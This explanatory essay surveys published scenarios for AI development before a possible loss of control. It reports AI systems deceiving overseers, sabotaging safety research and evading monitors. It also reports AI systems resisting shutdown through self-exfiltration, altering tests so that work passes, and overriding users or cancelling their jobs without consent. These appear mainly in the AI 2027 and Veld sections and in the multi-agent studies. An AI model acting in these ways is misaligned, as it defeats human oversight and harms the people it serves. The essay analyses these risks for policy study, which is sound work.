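# Scenarios for the Period Between Early, Seemingly Aligned AI Systems and Loss of Control over Advanced Agents

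## What the period is and how its scenarios are sorted

The period between early, seemingly aligned AI systems and loss of control over advanced agents is the time when AI systems are good enough to help build their successors, appear to do what people want, and still let people correct them or switch them off. Nobody knows how long it will last. Some forecasters expect it to last a few years, while others doubt that it will end dramatically. Researchers, think tanks and the British government have written scenarios for it, which describe what companies, states and AI systems might do and in what order.

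The period begins when AI systems do useful work in AI research and seem to have the aims their developers intend. It can end in three ways: people lose control of the systems, they hand AI research over to systems that really do have the intended aims (a safe handoff), or they stop developing more capable systems and do not resume. A safe handoff and a loss of control could look much the same at the time, because in both cases people step back and the AI systems carry on. They differ in the systems' aims, which developers have no reliable way to inspect.

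### The basic terms

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting without approval at each step. An agent asked to fix a faulty program, for example, can open the files, run the tests and rewrite the code until the tests pass. An agent is *aligned* if it has the aims its developers or users intend, in new situations as well as in tests. Instead of fixing the program, a misaligned agent might alter the tests so that they pass. A *seemingly aligned system* almost always behaves well, but nobody can confirm that its aims are the intended ones. An agent with a clean record over ten thousand repairs is one example, since the record would look the same if the agent had only learned to satisfy whoever checks its work.

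*Scheming* means hiding unwanted aims from overseers to act on them later. A scheming system might do honest safety research while people read every line, then plant a flaw once they stop. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose team at the AI Futures Project writes AI scenarios, considers scheming a central reason why testing may not establish whether a system is aligned. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he argued that a system that understands its own situation could hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to.

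*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace advanced AI systems. It can happen suddenly, as when a system copies itself onto hardware its developer cannot reach, or gradually, as when power grids and armies come to depend so heavily on AI systems that no one dares to switch them off. *AI takeover* is the narrower case in which AI systems seize power against human wishes. If a military command lets AI run its operations because its rivals do the same, and later cannot take them back, it has lost control without a takeover.

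*Superintelligence* is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, from chemistry to military strategy. An *intelligence explosion* is very rapid progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that each model helps build a better one sooner. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, set a modest threshold for when this process starts, which is when agents can speed up AI research and development as a whole at least threefold.

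A *frontier company* trains the most capable current models, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do. A *lead* is how long a developer or country could pause development before its nearest rival caught up, so a company six months ahead could spend six months on safety work and then be level with its rival. The *handoff* is when people let AI systems run AI research and safety work, including building their own successors. A company has handed off when its agents design, train and test the next model and its staff only read summaries of the work.

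*Compute* means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, such as the Nvidia processors in a data centre, and the work done on them. *Verification* is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it, for example by sending auditors into the other's data centres. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, like those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nobody can recall the parameters once they are online, so such models can shorten a lead and complicate an agreement.

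### December 2026

As of December 2026, the period has begun. Frontier companies use agents to write much of their code and do parts of the research for their next models. METR, an independent evaluator, has found that the length of task agents can complete on their own doubles within months. The systems mostly do what people ask, but agents acted against instructions in a series of incidents during 2026. In the July interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo put his median date for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028.

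Governments have so far left most decisions to the companies. In its *Summary* of its governance team's work, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research nonprofit that favours a global halt, described the situation in April 2026 as close to what it calls a light-touch world. Since then, the US government has reacted to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking ability. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that an accurate description of that reaction would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier, but he still thought the world was mostly on the path of a race.

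### Forecasts, recommendations and tests of policy

Published scenarios mix forecasts, recommendations, and scenarios for testing policy. A forecast describes what its writers expect, and events can prove it wrong. A recommendation describes what its writers want people to do, and it can be good advice even if people will probably not follow it. A scenario for testing policy describes a future in which a policy might have to work, and it only needs to be possible and different from the other test scenarios.

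The AI Futures Project has produced both of the best-known examples. *AI 2027*, from 2025, was a forecast. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, and its writers call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Kokotajlo's team put the chance of such a deal, or something like it, at 5–20%. The recommendation also contains forecasts. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the American government makes only good choices in the story, while every other country behaves as the forecasters expect, including by trying to thwart America when it has reason to. China's agreement to the deal is therefore a prediction, and readers can fairly dispute it as one.

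Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan in draft, objected that readers could hardly tell which parts were goals and which were included for realism. Thezvi found that many readers had the same trouble, though Thomas Larsen, defending the plan, pointed to a supplement that separates the two. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, criticized scenarios of this type more broadly for mixing descriptive, predictive and normative statements, and for including a level of detail that gives a false sense of coherence. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* repeats this criticism and replies that nobody expects the plan to happen exactly as written.

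Writing scenarios in detail can expose bad policy. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals look sound as abstract principles but run into difficulties as soon as someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. That seems right, and it is compatible with Krier's complaint. Working through a plan step by step can reveal a gap in it, but it doesn't make the plan more probable, and every added step makes the exact story less probable.

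Scenarios for testing policy avoid some of this trouble by not estimating likelihood. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, combines six critical uncertainties into five futures. It leaves out any action by the British government so that such actions can be tested against the scenarios, and it warns that the real future will contain elements of each. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning probabilities to its scenarios and decided against it. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay from a programme at Convergence Analysis, gives the underlying reason: neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions here, so a strategist should judge a strategy across several plausible futures. The number of scenarios that end in catastrophe therefore doesn't indicate its probability, and one catastrophe among five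 scenarios doesn't mean a one in five chance.

### Greenblatt's plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assigns odds to the scenarios in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He orders them by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to give up for safety. Less political will means a shorter lead to use for safety work.

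- **Plan A:** Strong international cooperation buys about ten years. Developers invest heavily in safety while AI capabilities rise slowly and under control.
- **Plan B:** The US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for a focused safety effort.
- **Plan C:** The leading company has only its own lead, two to nine months, and spends it on misalignment. It then hands off fast, perhaps by methods that Greenblatt calls "janky".
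- **Plan D:** The company as an institution hardly cares. A small team inside it gets a limited amount of compute, extracts what safety research it can from the AI systems and prepares a handoff that is plausibly safe.
- **Plan E:** Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, and the most useful thing left to do is to build political will.

Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The total risk is an average over the plans, with each plan's risk weighted by the chance that the world ends up in it:

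total risk = P(A) × 7% + P(B) × risk(B) + P(C) × risk(C) + P(D) × risk(D) + P(E) × 75%

The total must fall between the extremes of 7% and 75%, and where it falls depends on the weights. If ten percentage points of probability move from Plan E to Plan A, the total falls by 0.10 × (75 − 7), or 6.8 points, whatever the values for the plans in between. A move of the same size between two neighbouring plans changes the total by less, since the gap in risk is smaller, but it may be far easier to bring about. At a 20% chance, Plan E would add 15 points to the total, compared with 1.4 for Plan A.

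Kokotajlo's figures, as Rodriguez and Cox report them, allow a similar calculation for a plan much like Greenblatt's Plan A. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the deal happens, and thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people under current conditions. If the risk without a deal is 50%, the mildest reading of "more likely than not", then raising the chance of a deal from 5% to 20% cuts the overall risk from about 48% to 43%. Five points is an enormous gain when human survival or freedom is at stake, but 40 of the remaining 43 points come from worlds without a deal.

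Partly because of the same arithmetic, Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work to advance Plans C and D, which depend more on the staff and leaders of AI companies than on presidents. He still considers the *AI 2040* deal unlikely but worth pushing for, according to the reactions that thezvi collected.

Each of these numbers is one forecaster's judgement, either Greenblatt's or Kokotajlo's. Greenblatt placed second among 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, but such contests score predictions that come due within a year, and no one has observed a takeover or a Plan A from which to estimate a rate. The ordering of the plans is more reliable than the figures because it assumes only that more time and effort lower the risk.

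*AI 2040* and Greenblatt both label their plans with letters, but the two sets don't match exactly. thezvi lists Plans A to D in *AI 2040* as a coordinated slowdown with China, a fight with China that includes sabotage to gain time, a company using up its lead, and an outright race to superintelligence. These roughly match Greenblatt's first four plans. *AI 2040* also has a Plan S, for shutting everything down, which Greenblatt's list lacks, and it has no Plan E.

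### Trajectories sorted by what governments do

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, describes four trajectories, sorted by what governments do rather than by effort.

In *Light-Touch*, governments leave development to private companies. In a *US National Project*, the US government is heavily involved in development, races to superintelligence and tries to gain control over AI worldwide. *Threat of Sabotage* is a stand-off in which great powers keep each other's AI below a dangerous level by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far. It works only while each side can see the other's progress and can strike faster than the other can pull decisively ahead. This requires an awkward level of security, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let a rival state see how far a project has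 advanced. In the last trajectory, *Off Switch and Halt*, countries first build the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere, and later use them for a moratorium that might last decades.

Barnett and Scher rate each trajectory low, middling or high on four dangers: loss of control, war, misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors, and lock-in of a bad political order. They rate the risk of losing control as low under the halt, middling under sabotage, and high under both the national project and Light-Touch. They rate the risk of war as high under the national project and sabotage, and middling under Light-Touch. Only Light-Touch gets a high rating for misuse, because powerful models spread most freely there. Even the halt gets a middling rating for political lock-in, and Barnett and Scher also note that it is hard to implement and is not a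 complete strategy.

Barnett and Scher, who gave these grades, want a halt and call the other three trajectories reckless. Their grades also rest on the premise that loss of control is the default result of building superintelligence soon. They define loss of control to include AI systems disempowering humanity in pursuit of aims people do not share, which probably leads to extinction. Someone who expected alignment to be easy would grade the national project very differently on loss of control but might keep the same grades for war. Barnett and Scher describe the four trajectories as illustrative and expect reality to mix them. A Light-Touch world could turn into a national project within a year, and either could turn into sabotage.

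### Scenarios sorted by speed and concentration

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, sorts five scenarios by how fast AI improves and how few developers hold the most advanced systems. In *The Plateau*, shortages of data and money cause progress to level off, and smaller open models spread widely. In *Big AI*, agents become very capable but still need human oversight, and a handful of American companies come to dominate. *Diplomacy* and *Arms Race* follow the same course until 2027, after which a major AI incident slows development in *Diplomacy* and a state-backed training run produces a leap in *Arms Race*. In *Take-off*, AI systems automate AI research, and superintelligence follows.

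The Centre for Future Generations quantifies the ordering by speed. Compute in the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in The Plateau, threefold in Big AI, 3.25-fold in both Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5-fold in Take-off. Growth then slows in every scenario, most sharply in The Plateau. Since Diplomacy and Arms Race start at the same rate, politics separates them.

To arrive at the five scenarios, the team began with 25 factors and kept nine, such as whether AI research is automated, whether a method exists to align systems that people can no longer judge, and whether one developer is at least a year ahead. Treating each of the nine as true or false gives 512 combinations. The team threw out those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten families, and revised those families with the help of 20 outside experts.

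The team excluded some scenarios for reasons other than likelihood, so the set is not a forecast. It left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models circulate without large-scale misuse because misuse gives policymakers more to prepare for, and it stated that it was not judging those worlds unlikely. It also ruled out an AI arms race without automated AI research, on the view that governments would not otherwise treat AI as a top security priority. That claim about politics could be wrong.

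The team stopped adding new material in April 2025, and some of the scenarios now fit events less well than others. In the Plateau, general-purpose agents struggle with long tasks and progress flattens further by late 2026, whereas actual agents have kept improving. A slow future is still possible, but it would now have to come from slow adoption or from progress stalling later than the scenario describes.

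### How the schemes fit together

The three schemes overlap on six broad scenarios, though the fit is loose in several places.

| Scenario | Greenblatt | Barnett and Scher | Özcan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race with little restraint | Plans D and E | Light-Touch | Take-off |
| AI spreads slowly | no counterpart | no counterpart | The Plateau |
| A few companies use their lead for safety | Plan C | Light-Touch | Big AI, in part |
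| A national government slows or takes over development | Plan B | US National Project; Threat of Sabotage | Arms Race |
| The United States and China verify a slowdown | Plan A | Off Switch, short of a full Halt | Diplomacy |
| A treaty halts frontier development | no counterpart | Off Switch and Halt | Diplomacy, if its pause held |

The gaps arise from what the schemes were designed to do. Greenblatt and MIRI's team both assume very powerful AI, so neither scheme covers worlds where it doesn't arrive or matters less than expected. Light-Touch appears twice because a government that stands aside may get a careful company or a careless one. A scheme built around governments doesn't separate these cases, but separating them is the main purpose of Greenblatt's. Big AI fits only partly because dominance gives a few companies room to be careful but doesn't make them want to be. In one of its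 endings, called Silicon Blackmail, the companies grow too strong for governments to challenge.

The Threat of Sabotage scenario fits these categories least well. It restrains AI without any agreement, but Barnett and Scher think a stable version might need so much mutual monitoring that it would resemble an international off switch.

### The beliefs behind the choice of scenario

People who study the same evidence still favour different rows of the table. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues offer an explanation based on three doctrines they identify in experts' public statements. The *dominance doctrine* holds that whoever first builds superintelligence gains a military and economic advantage so large that no one else can resist. The *extinction doctrine* holds that people will lose control of superintelligence, which will likely lead to human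 extinction or permanent disempowerment. The *replacement doctrine* holds that AI will take over many human tasks, perhaps nearly all of them, while states, markets and the balance of power continue in recognisable form.

Believers in dominance and in extinction largely agree about the technology. Both expect superintelligence soon and expect automated research to speed it up. They disagree only about whether anyone will find a way to control such a system before it exists. The first group thinks someone will, which gives them a reason to want a national project, since they think the worst outcome is for a rival to arrive first. The second sees the same project as a race to build something nobody will control. Believers in replacement reject the premise the other two groups share about how far AI will transform the world, so they think most of the plans above impose heavy burdens to prevent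 something that will not happen.

The doctrines have no sharp boundaries, as Amadori and colleagues acknowledge, and many experts hedge between them. But the estimates they reproduce for the chance of human extinction through loss of control range from zero for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, puts it at 50%. The figures are not strictly comparable. For example, the 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes deliberate misuse. However, differences in definition could not account for such a wide range.

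Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, saw the same divide in the quarrel over *AI 2040*. In remarks that thezvi reproduces, he wrote that he would side with the plan's critics if he were confident that AI is a normal technology, and would stand closer to its supporters if he were confident of superintelligence by 2030, but he is confident of neither. He suggested that the two camps agree in advance on a list of triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or a super-pandemic, and take a slowdown more seriously if enough of them occur by a set date. Both camps could accept this because each expects events to prove it right. Thezvi liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have already pressed on despite several developments that were once considered obvious warnings.

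## Companies race and deploy with little restraint

In this scenario, companies build more capable AI systems as fast as they can and deploy them as soon as they are useful, while governments either help or don't interfere. This could happen without anyone changing course. It also has committed supporters, who think moving fast is both more likely and better.

### The case for speed

Much of the case for moving fast rests on AI's benefits. If AI can find cures and prevent accidents, each year of delay means the deaths of people it would have saved. In a 2023 essay quoted by TechRadar, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He called deaths that a blocked AI system would have prevented "a form of murder". Similarly, adherents of effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement, see unrestricted progress in AI as a solution to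 humanity's problems, according to *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), a critical article in *Science*.

Rivalry with China gives the US government its own reason to race. The Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* (2025) quotes the preamble to the administration's plan, in which President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". On this view, American caution achieves little if a less cautious China builds advanced AI first, because everyone would then have to live with China's systems.

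The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* also reflects a distrust of regulators. It lists removing "red tape and onerous regulation" first among its measures for innovation, and Tech Policy Press (2025) saw it as deepening the split with the Biden administration's focus on safety. Supporters argue that regulators get blamed for harmful products but not for useful ones that never get built, so they err towards delay. Supporters also fear that large companies will shape the rules to keep out small ones. The plan does address safety, however, by proposing investment in ways to interpret, control and evaluate AI systems.

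Wide deployment also helps developers find faults while AI systems are still too weak to do great damage. Millions of users make requests that no tester thought of, and they complain when something goes wrong. This depends on faults appearing while developers can still correct them, as most software faults do. A scheming system would behave well until people could no longer correct it, so users' complaints would not expose the problem in time.

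### *AI 2027* up to the vote

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the best-known story of how a race could end in loss of control. Its five writers ran about 25 tabletop exercises and received comments from more than 100 people before publishing it. They chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They were much less confident in the part set after 2026, when AI begins to speed up AI research substantially.

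The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025 its agents are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain then trains a model called Agent-1 to be especially good at AI research, and by early 2026 the company improves its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. The rest of the story depends on coding being a large enough part of AI research that faster coding speeds up the whole, and on companies using scarce compute for their own research when they could sell it to customers.

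By January 2027, Agent-2 has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's research, and OpenBrain keeps the model in-house. In February, Chinese spies and hackers steal it by copying about 4% of its parameters from each of about 25 servers, which takes under two hours. For the theft to help China, OpenBrain's security must be too weak to stop a state, and China must have enough compute to use the model. In the scenario, China has about a tenth of the world's compute, so its leading company, DeepCent, progresses half as fast as OpenBrain. That is fast enough to change the politics in Washington, where anyone who proposes slowing down now has to explain what would happen if DeepCent kept going.

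Agent-3 arrives in March and automates coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which match 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times faster than with people alone, because coding is not the only constraint. Progress reaches ten times the human-only rate in June and fifty times in September, when Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research. To get from four to fifty, the systems have to acquire research taste, meaning good judgement about which experiments to run. The scenario requires that training can instil this judgement as it did coding skill, although feedback is slower and data scarcer. It also requires that algorithms still have a long way to improve, because a company moving fifty times faster would reach any limit fifty times sooner.

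Oversight gets harder over the same months. OpenBrain lets Agent-3 reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. These could carry over a thousand times more information, but people cannot read them. Training rewards results that look good, and OpenBrain can check honesty only on narrow technical questions. Agent-3 is caught deceiving its overseers less often as training goes on, which could mean that it has become more honest or better at lying. Agent-4, which is trained even more heavily, develops its own aims, roughly to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. It starts designing a successor that will share them.

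This scenario requires that training for success crowds out the honesty that developers also tried to instil, and that nobody can see this happening. According to the scenario itself, if the systems that automate research still reasoned in mostly faithful English, people would notice misalignment much more easily, and the whole story would be more optimistic.

The safety team notices a worrying pattern but has no proof of sabotage or deception. When random noise is added to copies of Agent-4, its performance on some safety research improves, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes that scan its internal activity for thoughts of deception also go off repeatedly, but these probes are prone to false alarms.

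In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo. A committee of company and government representatives then votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind. Two switched votes would have reversed the result, and the scenario has another ending in which OpenBrain slows down. The decision to continue depends on both ambiguous evidence and a short lead. The committee might well have voted to stop if OpenBrain had been two years ahead, or if the evidence had included a plan for sabotage written in plain English.

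### The race ending

OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear. In November Agent-4 completes Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is far better than people at both research and office politics, and it uses this skill to win the trust of the committee, then of senior politicians and the military. AI 2027 notes that the plot would hold even if Agent-5 lobbied no better than an ordinary corporate lobbyist. The plot does require people to be willing to hand over real responsibilities, which they do because the advice is excellent and they believe China is close behind.

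During 2028, each country's leading AI system warns its generals that the other side is building terrible weapons. Each government lets its system direct new factories, and by the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month. The scenario needs the robots because an AI system that killed its human workers before machines could run mines, power stations and chip plants would soon lose its own power supply. This part of the scenario therefore depends on an industrial build-out far faster than any in history.

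In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms race and replace both systems with a jointly designed successor. The deal is a sham because the successor carries out a bargain between the two misaligned systems. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone. According to the scenario, people probably had their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, about two and a half years earlier. Between those dates, most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and people grow more confident with each quiet week that the alignment problem is solved.

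If six steps in this story each had an 80% chance, given the ones before, all six would happen about 26% of the time. At 60% each, they would all happen less than 5% of the time. But several steps could be replaced by other events with the same effect. Without the theft, for example, competition from American rivals could create the pressure to continue. The two least plausible steps are the rise from fourfold to fiftyfold progress within six months and the speed of the robot build-out. The vote is the most plausible because it requires no new technology and the committee only has to be unwilling to lose a race over inconclusive evidence.

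### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to loss of control that requires neither scheming nor a sudden jump in ability. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they cannot function without people. Citizens steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also do so without trying, because a system that depends on human work has to keep the workers alive and reasonably willing. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken.

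In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want wages, and because the buyers also earn money from useful work. If AI replaces that work, income no longer goes to workers by default, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't. People also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, so human workers become scarcer and less skilled, which strengthens the case for replacing them.

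Governments have also needed citizens to pay taxes, fill offices and serve in armies, which has given citizens leverage even over autocrats. States that live on oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens. A state funded by AI companies' profits might do the same, and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd would no longer be a check on it. Ideologies that ruined their believers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could sustain such an ideology without human believers.

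Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not restrain one another, because a remedy in one can shift the burden to another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs them.

In the milder outcome, people grow richer but lose their say in what the economy is for. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough, because either outcome could occur even if every system followed its instructions. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the process, but they suggest measuring it, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

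The argument holds only if AI outperforms people in nearly every role and competition punishes every company or country that holds back. Workers keep their bargaining power where AI only assists them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also objects that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose their influence. The objection is fair, because progress in AI depends on paying customers, stable governments and long supply chains, and a society that was failing its members might not sustain all three. A breakdown would make a steady decline into permanent powerlessness less likely, though it would not be a good outcome either.

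### Competing AI systems

In *AI 2027*, one American company, OpenBrain, dominates. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by Steven Veld, keeps the same dates but changes two main assumptions. Two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists being shut down.

The close race pushes companies to sell their models early. A hospital network uses one of these models to update its medication software, and four patients die after the model removes a safety check to make the program faster. Public anger leads Congress to fund safety research, and the company that made the model raises the share of compute it devotes to safety from 4% to 9%. So when news of Agent-4's misalignment leaks, the government is more prepared to act, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

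Agent-4 has prepared for this by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and forming an alliance with China's leading system. It then publishes its parameters and offers its services to dozens of governments, and more than a dozen accept. Within weeks the two allies control enough weapons to threaten a catastrophe, though they would probably lose an open fight. They negotiate a settlement with Elara-3, an aligned system that works for the United States. The three divide the universe beyond Earth, and Elara-3, the only one acting for people, gets just a quarter. Humanity survives and prospers, but most people never hear about the negotiations.

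Veld concludes that competition tempts companies to skimp on safety but also brings powerful models to market sooner, where the public and the government can see what they do. Veld thinks this earlier exposure probably lowers the risk of losing control. More developers also means more variety, which makes both an aligned system and a misaligned one more likely. The aligned one benefits from human help and from having the truth on its side, while the misaligned one can break laws and exploit any field in which attack is easier than defence.

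The outcome then depends on whether people can tell the two apart in time. In the story, Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other for a week, and human scientists find the results ambiguous. Kokotajlo, commenting on the scenario, found the shift from upheaval to treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic. He also conceded that Agent-4 accepting its shutdown without a fight is a flaw in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

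### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

In Veld's story, American officials remove Agent-4's parameters from the major platforms, but by then copies are everywhere. The same would be true of any model whose parameters are public. A company that only sells access to a model keeps the parameters on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse, ban a customer, fix a fault or switch the model off. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can copy it, run it offline and retrain it to drop its safeguards, and the developer cannot know how many copies exist. Deleting the original does not affect the copies, and a safer version replaces the old one only where users choose to install it.

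In *AI 2027*, outside testers find that a model called Agent-3-mini, after some retraining, could guide amateurs through designing a biological weapon. Terrorists can get little out of the model while it stays on OpenBrain's servers, but if its parameters got out, OpenBrain could do nothing to stop them from using it.

Governments would still have some control through hardware. The largest models need many expensive chips, so a state could ban data centres from running a particular model and send inspectors to check. In Veld's scenario, the United States offers other countries a share of its compute in exchange for such inspections. This control weakens as chips get cheaper and as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models.

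Open-weight models have spread anyway because they are cheap, easy to adapt, and let users keep their data private. Some American companies now build products on Chinese ones. The White House plan aims to encourage open-weight AI, and many supporters of fast AI development welcome it because it keeps a few large companies from controlling the technology. But open-weight models also limit what those companies could achieve by holding back. If every American frontier company paused, the Chinese models already in American products would keep working, and anyone could still modify them.

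### Agents in groups

Increasingly, companies run agents in teams, and agents working for different people interact through shared resources. Three studies from autumn 2026 examined how such groups behave.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each and discharging the others at $500 each, for an average of at least $1,445. Each finished program therefore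 showed how the agent or team had weighed patients' lives against money.

Teams sacrificed more patient safety than single agents did, catching a smaller share of sepsis cases. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7, and about one with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The second task was to write a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicted how its teams would do on the other.

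The researchers had another model read the transcripts to find out why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program or to discover that it harmed patients, and those that did were less likely to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but they explained the recommender results less well. Psychologists call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders each assume that somebody else will help.

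Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements before assigning work. All five models came from Anthropic, so other developers' models might behave differently.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent acting for everyone with groups in which each person had their own agent. It tested five models from three developers in 77 scenarios across four settings. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight compute budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not.

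Many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI's and Qwen's models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. In another setting, personal assistants arranging shared meals and trips overrode one user's explicit request at least once in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model.

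The remedies worked, but one that helped in one setting could be useless in another. Adding a team lead improved the use of the compute budget, but letting only a lead place the final order did almost nothing for the personal assistants, which failed because they paid before reading their messages. When the software made them read first, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with about 46% when the runs were simply retried. In a simulated clinic, firmer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent.

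The scenarios create scarcity on purpose, so they don't show how often agents fail people in everyday use. The experiments may also overstate how well the remedies work, because they let someone appoint a lead, and nobody has that authority over agents that belong to strangers.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices, which can be a weakness. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups running on a model called Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number, and fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. The different numbers gave otherwise identical agents a reason to act differently. This did not work on every model. Agents running on a model called Haiku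 made the same choice whatever number they received.

None of these failures involves a hidden aim, so they are poor evidence for the race ending of *AI 2027*. They fit better with the slower routes, in which each agent does roughly its own job and nobody oversees the whole system. A company in a hurry might test its model as a single agent, approve it and sell it to customers who run it in teams. Judging by Srinivasan and colleagues' evidence, the company would have learned little from that test about how those teams behave.

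### The reply from supporters of speed

People who favor rapid deployment can accept most of this and see it as support for their view. Researchers found these faults because they already had agents to experiment on, and some of the remedies required only a job title and a page of instructions. *AI 2027* can also support an argument for openness. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-4 to itself, and the public learns of Agent-4 only through a leak. If many outsiders had been using such systems, more people could have noticed that something was wrong, and Veld's scenario suggests that they would have demanded action sooner.

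They can also point out that waiting harms people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make extinction risk from AI a serious subject, now argues that good policy must weigh AI's potential benefits as well as its risks. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* reports that his analysis finds extremely long delays rarely optimal, even under pessimistic assumptions, because people keep suffering and dying in the meantime. Some supporters go further and say that speculation about the distant future should not outweigh the interests of the billions of people alive today, since hardly any other policy has to meet that standard.

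Bostrom's case against very long delays leaves room for short ones, so Beff Jezos, a leading voice of effective accelerationism, overstated it when he praised Bostrom for endorsing acceleration. The accelerationist reply is most convincing for the wide use of present systems, whose faults users can mostly see and developers can mostly repair. It is much weaker for the central decision in *AI 2027*, where a company lets a system it has reason to distrust build the next one. The successor would inherit the fault before users could report it.

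## AI spreads slowly, like earlier technologies

In this scenario AI keeps improving, perhaps quickly, but takes decades to transform the world because people and institutions are slow to put new technology to use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. Companies may still race to build better models, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the race matters less than its supporters and critics suppose, because a model does little good or harm until people use it.

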